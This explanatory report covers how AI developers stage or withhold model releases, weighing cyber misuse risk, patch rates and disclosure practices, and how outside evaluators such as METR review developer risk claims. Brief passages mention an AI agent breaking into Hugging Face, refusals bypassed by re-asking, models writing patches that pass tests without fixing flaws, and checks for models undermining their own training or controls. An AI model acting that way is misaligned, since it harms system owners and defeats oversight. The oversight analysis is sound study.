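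An invented example shows how holding a model back can reduce harm or increase it. Suppose criminals with a new model would break into 10 hospitals a month, and hospitals with the same model could steadily repair their systems until the rate fell to 5 after six months. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, criminals break into about 45 hospitals in those six months. If it gives the model only to hospitals for six months before releasing it to everyone, and the criminals have no substitute, they break into none during the delay and 5 a month afterwards. But if only some hospitals get the model early, the rate after the delay might be 8 a month. The delay still prevents 45 break-ins, but afterwards there are three more each month than if everyone had received the model at once. If that gap lasted longer than 15 months, the delay would cause more break-ins than it prevented.

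### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by hosted models and older technology, such as web search. OpenAI used the same idea when it compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download.

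Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to assess whether open models add to risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six studies could still be right, but they didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

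Using this method, the team reached different conclusions about different kinds of misuse. In 2024, it judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and the team knew of no case where they had succeeded with an open model. The team found that open image models added considerable risk, as people were already using them to make sexual images of others without their consent.

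Kapoor and colleagues based their judgement about software flaws on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits made the last assumption much less likely to hold.

Marginal risk also depends on what a release is compared with. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's warning that large-scale harm would follow if Anthropic published the model's weights. This is a good argument against open weights, but Anthropic could also have sold hosted access in April with whatever safeguards it had. To measure what the restriction achieved, we would have to compare it with that kind of release, and the difference in harm is probably much smaller than it would be with open weights.

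Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only known dangers.

### A race between attackers and defenders

Commey models the argument for delaying release as a race between defenders and attackers. Selected defenders get the model first, but it protects them only once they have deployed something made with it, such as a repaired program. Meanwhile, sophisticated attackers try to get a substitute, perhaps by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. The head start works only if defenders deploy their protections before attackers get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

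Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of *m* per year, so that they take 1/*m* years on average. Attackers find substitutes at a rate of *s* per year, and the developer waits *t* years before the public release. The chance that defenders finish first is

*P* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would win if the developer never released the model. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the release.

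With *m* = 0.5, *s* = 4 and a one-year window, the fraction is 0.111 and the bracket is 0.989, so the chance is 0.11. A longer window would hardly help these defenders, because attackers are eight times as fast.

| Average time for defenders | Average time for attackers | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (*m* = 0.5) | 3 months (*s* = 4) | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 13 days | 0.08 |
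| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 9 weeks | 0.33 |
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 2 weeks (*m* = 26) | 12.6 months (*s* = 0.95) | 13 days | 0.60 |

Commey chose the rates of 2.5 and 0.95 to illustrate the model and did not measure them. The 13-day window matches the length of Google's restriction of Argon, and the nine-week window matches the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5.

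In a window as short as 13 days, the attackers' speed hardly matters. Even if attackers could not get a substitute, the defenders' chance would rise only from 8.4% to 8.5%. The defenders' own speed matters a great deal, as the last row shows. That row uses Anthropic's estimate from May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The estimate is optimistic about how soon users are protected, because they also have to install the patch.

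The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week. That is reasonable if they steal the model, but less so if the substitute comes from a rival, who needs time to train one. If no substitute could appear in the first four months, and the developer waited that long, defenders with *m* = 2.5 would have a 57% chance of finishing first. If substitutes took four months on average but could arrive at any time, the chance would be only 45%, however long the developer waited. The formula may therefore understate the value of withholding a model that attackers can't easily steal.

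### When each release policy does best

Restriction also delays the defenders who don't get access. Commey shows that it gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over these defenders if the attackers find substitutes faster. At Commey's illustrative rates, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year, while an excluded defender, whose rate is 0.70 per year, has a 50% chance. Immediate release would give both groups the model, raising the chance of having it or a substitute by then by 50 percentage points for the defender and 39 for the attacker.

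Whether to release the model also depends on what attackers and defenders can each do with it, and attackers may be able to do more. Defenders may also find substitutes faster, and so gain less from its release. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and attackers at 0.2, release would add about 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected ability after a year as to defenders'.

Commey compares policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for publishing weights, which nobody can take back. The table shows how often each of four policies scored best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, first with Commey's main ranges and then with wider ones.

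| Policy | When it tends to do best | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, with no public weights | Unskilled people would misuse the model severely, and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Access for selected defenders, then open weights with safeguards | Misuse by unskilled people is fairly high, but broad access for defenders is valuable | 31.3% | 23.7% |
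| Immediate open weights with safeguards | Such misuse is moderate | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | Such misuse is very low | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed, and they are not the chances that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access did best in only 7.7% of combinations, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ranges.

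The result also depends on how much benefit open release is assumed to bring. Commey starts by assuming that open weights with safeguards bring more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access. Controlled access did best in 31.5% of combinations when the extra benefits of release were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% when they were in the highest. A reader who doubts that open weights help so much could use the same equations and prefer to keep the weights private.

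None of the four policies quite matches Google's release of Argon. Commey's second policy ends with publishing the weights, but Google ended with hosted access, which gives attackers less access to the model.

### How soon rivals matched Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence that holding a model back causes only a short delay comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 30 April, Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Anthropic had announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview only 23 days earlier. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

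Cheaper models could do some of the same work as Claude Mythos. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an analysis in which a smaller model did equally well but needed more help from the person prompting it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had published. Reproducing a published analysis may be easier than finding a new flaw in a large program, so these models were only partial substitutes.

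Rivals took longer to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which Epoch AI described as its main advantage. SC Magazine UK reported that GPT-5.6 had passed it on ExploitBench. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 about 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at first only for vetted partners.

A competitor's hosted model is also a better substitute for defenders than for attackers, who have to get past its safeguards and can lose their accounts. Attackers don't face these obstacles with open-weight models, so the progress of those models is a better guide to when attackers could freely use a similar ability.

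The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the best hosted ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On tests of particular skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had fewer of these simulations and considered them weaker evidence.

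The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. It warns that the lag doesn't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had observed.

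Moonshot's Kimi K3 provides a first test. Its weights became public almost 16 weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was the best open-weight model at offensive hacking in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But K3 could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench, which Mythos Preview had completed for about half of the test's flaws.

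Anthropic's restriction therefore probably did little to limit access to models that could find flaws, but more to limit access to models that could write the hardest exploits. It is less clear how much it slowed the most capable attackers, because a government might have secretly built or stolen a similar model, and no public benchmark would show when it did. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, but this estimate also concerns known models rather than what a particular attacker has.

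### How many flaws defenders fixed

Defenders found software flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. The figures below are from 2 November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
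| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent some of the reports directly, without outside review.

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than two months earlier, in early September. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total over those two months. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger listed another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

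Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws and VulnCheck counts 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains much of the difference. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same article as its count. Anthropic's figure is the better estimate of how many patches exist, but most of the reported flaws remain unpatched by either count.

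Both counts leave out repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own software. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Outsiders can't count all the partners' repairs, because companies often fix their own products without announcing each flaw.

The numbers are also low partly because many of the entries were recent. Anthropic added more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after early September. Maintainers usually get 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and many had not yet had that long.

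Defenders are short of people as well as time. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described a lack of people to check its findings as the main limit on its work. The new service offers projects free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. This lets more defenders benefit from those models without direct access to them, but it leaves some of the checking to volunteers.

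Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that by early November he had assessed 34 of them with Anthropic's scanner and other tools. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were real but minor. VulnCheck lists the other nine as still awaiting assessment. Projects less heavily checked than curl may get more useful reports, but a small team can lose a lot of time to false alarms.

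AI may not remove this bottleneck soon. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under various conditions. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers still thought models could help if engineers who knew the software supervised them. Six difficult flaws are not a fair sample of all repairs, but a head start would matter most for flaws like these.

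Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster than open-source volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not need the restricted model, Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.7 was already on general sale. Mythos Preview could find flaws that weaker models missed, but these results suggest that many organisations would have gained more from help with repairs than from a better model for finding flaws.

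VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers may have left the other flaws alone because Anthropic kept them secret until a patch was ready. The low number is therefore also consistent with defenders having had a successful head start.

### What restriction costs

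Restrictions on a model can hinder defenders during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Commey, the company's security team tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the AI agent that had broken into its systems, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

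Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own for work that hosted models refuse, but it didn't conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards. A developer can also have its model refuse approved defenders less often, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue, but this helps only if the defender is approved before the attack starts.

Restriction also prevents some research. Kapoor and colleagues note that outsiders need a model's weights for several kinds of work on interpretability, security and safety. Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder research, such as simulations of online behavior that need a model to produce the toxic language some people use. Companies regularly retire hosted models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Publishing weights would solve only some of these problems, since researchers often need the training data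 as well.

Another drawback is that the developer gains power over other people's work. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for everyone who relies on it. If many products depend on the same model, they may also share its faults. Open weights let other companies set different rules and compete to offer services, but they do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make AI chips.

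A developer has little financial reason to give access to the defenders it excludes. Commey observes that the developer doesn't bear those defenders' losses, so it may restrict a model more than is good for the public.

### Differential access

Supporters of restriction answer that developers can choose whose access to delay. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call this differential access, which means controlling who may use models with strong hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are examples. On this view, if defenders are excluded, developers should admit more of them rather than release the model to everyone.

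Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt defend the strategy but think the companies' programmes focus too much on access. A defender also needs skilled staff and a way to fit the model into its daily work. Hospitals and power companies often can't install every patch, because their systems have to run all day. They may need help deciding which flaws matter most and protecting the systems they can't repair. Expense is another obstacle, because Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

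One proposal is for the US government to arrange access to withheld models for its agencies and for operators of essential services, and to develop cheaper defensive tools and common standards. The government knows more than AI companies do about threats to national security, and it is responsible for much software that the companies' partners don't maintain. But this would give the government some of the power over access rather than spread it widely, and defenders in other countries might still have to wait.

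Admitting more defenders also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricted models are valuable targets, so the programme is only as secure as the weakest of the developer, its contractors and its partners. Commey's formula leaves out this kind of leak. A programme with thousands of members might protect much more software than one with 50, but attackers might also get access sooner.

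Some systems would remain exposed even if all defenders had access to the withheld model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much important software people could repair in months of private access, and what "will never get fixed". If a water company will never update an old control system, a longer delay only postpones the date when more attackers can exploit its flaws. That is still worth something if the developer can keep the model private for years.

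### Unskilled attackers

Withholding a model may still reduce harm when the most capable attackers already have a substitute. A government can train its own model or steal one, but a teenager or a petty criminal usually can't. In Commey's mathematical model, these unskilled attackers gain the most from public release because they have almost no other way to get the ability. Controlled access did best in 38.2% of combinations when the harm these attackers would do was in the highest quarter of its range, but in only 2.5% when it was in the lowest.

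Safeguards can deter some unskilled people from misusing a model, even if a skilled attacker could remove them. Commey assumes, for illustration, that safeguards on open weights prevent 62% of unskilled misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. If those figures were realistic, a developer could publish the weights and still avoid much of the harm.

The safeguards on some current open models probably deter hardly anyone. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, which takes no skill. To stop unskilled attackers from using models like these, the developer would probably have to keep the weights private.

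An unskilled person may still fail to turn the model's help into a successful attack. Commey says nobody has measured how many people would succeed only because of a public release, how much damage they would do, how long sophisticated attackers would need to find a substitute for the model, or how long defenders would need to turn access into working protection.

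## How much do developers disclose about what they withhold?

Much of the evidence about whether a restriction works belongs to the company that imposed it. To judge the decision, an outsider needs the answers to six questions:

1. Which version did the developer withhold?
2. Why did it withhold that version?
3. Which test results did it rely on?
4. Who got access, and how did the developer choose them?
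5. What would change the decision?
6. Who outside the company checked the evidence?

The table applies these questions to six decisions. "Yes" means the developer answered clearly enough for an outsider to use the answer, and "partly" means it left out something important. "No" means the answer is in neither the company statements nor the news reports discussed here. The scores are this reference's own, and they measure only how much the developer disclosed, not whether the decision was good.

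| Decision | Version | Reason | Test results | Access | What would change it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta withholds Llama 2 34B (2023) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced hacking functions (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
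| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| OpenAI keeps its mathematics model internal (2026) | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

No developer gets a "yes" for disclosing what would change its decision. Anthropic and OpenAI named the kind of improvement they were waiting for, mainly better safeguards, but didn't say how good those safeguards had to be. Meta implied that it would release the 34B model after more red teaming. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had a public threshold for dangerous ability but set no limit on how much the release could add to what other open models already offered. Google gets a "no" because it asked Argon's testers for feedback without saying what feedback would make it wait.

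Some of the other scores are also debatable. Meta said it withheld the 34B model because it had run out of time, but didn't explain why it had enough time for the 70B. Most of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found were still secret, but it gets a "yes" for test results because Anthropic published its tests of exploit writing, which mattered more to the decision. Argon gets only "partly" because Google's safety report is dated October, after the restriction had begun.

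The "yes" scores for outside checks are generous. Outsiders tested Mythos Preview and Astra and reviewed the method for gpt-oss, but the developers didn't need their approval for the final decision.

OpenAI's mathematics model has the lowest scores for disclosure. Mathematicians can check its proofs, but OpenAI has said little about the model except that it is working to release it responsibly. In a restricted launch, the developer has to explain something because customers and partners need to know what they are getting, but it has no such need when it keeps a model to itself.

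### Broader measures of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies. A team led from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and gives a point for each adequate answer. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The two years are hard to compare because the team changed some questions and added companies, but without three of the newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, the average would still have been only about 46. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

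Stanford CRFM scores disclosure strictly. Its *Google Transparency Report* gives Google five of the 20 points for training data. Google lost one point because it introduced its list of ways it gets data with the words "for example", so the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on the same question. A company can sometimes earn a point without revealing anything, for instance by stating that a contract forbids it to disclose what it paid for data.

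Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models were used and with what effects. The missing information about use matters most for release decisions, because outsiders need it to tell whether a safeguard or restriction prevented any harm. But the index is a poor guide to which models companies withhold, because it scores one flagship model per company. A company could get full marks without mentioning a stronger model it uses internally.

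In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards, the documentation published with models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations. Most of the cards came from small projects, so the study doesn't show how well the largest companies report their tests. It does suggest that developers can publish a model card and still omit what readers need to judge the model's risks.

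### Three disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. The first card was short and didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, though Google later published more. The word "experimental" may have described how finished the product was, but it didn't affect who could misuse it. Anthropic's policy had a similar problem with the word "public" when the company restricted Mythos Preview.

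In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This argument was reasonable, since OpenAI had published safety tests of some stronger models, but a weaker model can have worse safeguards, and outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4.1 needed no separate report. A month later, OpenAI published a web page with safety scores for several models, including GPT-4.1.

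When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta published the weights of a different version, which later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in small print, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer.

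Developers usually withhold a variant because they think it is worse or more dangerous than the one they release. Meta instead withheld the variant of Maverick that people liked better and used its score to promote the version it released. Anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking therefore downloaded a different model from the one that was ranked.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score is misleading even if every test is fair. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Readers can correct for this only if the developer discloses how many variants it tested.

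### Models that nobody announces

Outsiders usually learn about an unreleased model because the developer wants them to. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed their mathematics models by publishing what the models had proved. Otherwise, outsiders depend on leaks, such as the employees' accounts in Axios, or accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If a company trains a model, finds a problem and quietly drops the model, reporters and researchers may have nothing to find.

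Any list of known cases is therefore biased, including the table above. Suppose a company withholds 20 models in a year, four because they could be misused and 16 because they were poor or expensive to run, and announces three of the four but only one of the 16. Misuse would then be the reason in 75% of the cases outsiders see, but in only 20% of all cases. The bias could also run the other way if a company hid its most dangerous models to avoid alarming the public or regulators. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger. But the known cases probably make developers look more open than they are, since a model that nobody has heard of would score "no" on all six questions.

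One way to reduce this bias is to pick a date and ask about every important model that exists on that date, whether or not the company has announced it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did something like this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies took part voluntarily and could decide which non-public facts appeared in the report. But METR chose the period, so a company that took part couldn't wait until it had a flattering model to show.

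Anthropic's risk reports also have a coverage date. The August 2026 report covered models that existed on 15 July, including an internal model that Anthropic called only Model 2. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though weaker in some areas. Without the coverage date, Anthropic could have left Model 2 out until it was ready to sell the model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

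Anthropic's August risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

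METR could read some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding them, someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

METR also had less freedom than an ordinary critic because Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The larger limitation was that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the facts in the report but couldn't independently check those facts.

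An earlier review shows why both kinds of check matter. In May, METR (2026) examined a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that it showed little about overall risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the months of public use since February suggested that the model couldn't automate such research.

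Anthropic had been right about the risk but had not shown that it was right. When METR earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, it read five passages that were not in the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for 11 weeks from August to October for its next assessment. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed underlying data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

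METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The benchmark data alone don't show which estimate is better, so METR's other evidence matters a lot.

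According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative for their conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about its contents.

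### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly at the end of its development. OpenAI has given some of them early checkpoints before launch since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late for some risks. Staff may already have been using the model for months by then, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and security as well as on the model. Apollo points out that a test of the final checkpoint couldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

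On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what the six publish about risk, although it can still require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed a month later with four groups, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, testing and internal use among the stages they will examine. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

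Transluce, a nonprofit research group, published the most detailed access terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' full reasoning and some of OpenAI's private alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

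Transluce can publish results about released models but not about internal-only ones. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question OpenAI's management. The arrangement could therefore improve OpenAI's decisions about a withheld model without helping anyone else judge those decisions.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what evaluators have failed to ask about. Apollo's evaluators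 have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to work more closely with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and the four groups were credible. He agreed, however, that it fell short of Altman's promise.

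Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, a broader objection that also applies to the more generous arrangement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

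METR takes no payment for these assessments, and it has twice publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite, even if politeness never changes its conclusions.

The need for an invitation also affects which models outside evaluators check. METR labels each of its model assessments as done either in partnership with the developer or without its involvement. The second group includes DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later set of DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR didn't need permission to study these models because anyone could download their weights. Without the developer's help, it can't study a hosted model as closely, and it can't study an unreleased one at all.

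### Hazardous details and convenient ones

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A full account of how a model planned a biological weapon would help people make one, and the details of an unpatched software flaw would help people exploit it. Anthropic handled the problem of software flaws fairly well with Mythos Preview by publishing only hashes of its descriptions of the flaws until they were fixed.

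Google withheld details of its training data and told the Stanford team that disclosing them could help attackers plant harmful material in the data or extract private information from the model. This is plausible for a list of the websites that Google collects from, but much less plausible for the total amount of data or the share of it in each language. Google gave no reason for withholding those two figures.

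Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Faster progress at a careless competitor could be dangerous, and Anthropic would also lose customers. The redactions therefore serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, as does its limit on using Fable 5 to build language models. METR read the redacted evidence and could say that its conclusions depended on it, but couldn't show the public whether each redaction was necessary.

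The August risk report offers a clearer example of convenient secrecy. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less certain sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the omitted sentence would have told readers that Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own thresholds, and it contained no research method that a competitor could copy.

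Developers could answer most of the six questions without revealing anything hazardous. Partners' names may be an exception, since thieves could target their accounts, but a developer can still describe how it chose its partners, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI has already published how often Astra refuses disguised hacking requests. Attackers would learn little more from the rate it requires before widening access, although a developer might worry that publishing the standard its safeguards must meet would help them. Publishing the required rate would let outsiders notice if OpenAI later accepted a lower one, which may be one reason companies prefer not to publish such figures.

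## Could staged release follow a common standard?

Google gave vetted defenders 13 days with Gemini 4 Argon before the public could use it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for nine weeks before it sold a similar model with more safeguards. Each company chose its own tests, waiting period and reason for ending it. A common standard could settle some of these choices for all developers.

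A reporting standard would specify what a developer must tell outsiders, such as the date on which each group got access. A procedural standard would specify what the developer must do, such as have an outside group test the model before launch. An outcome standard would specify which test results rule out a release.

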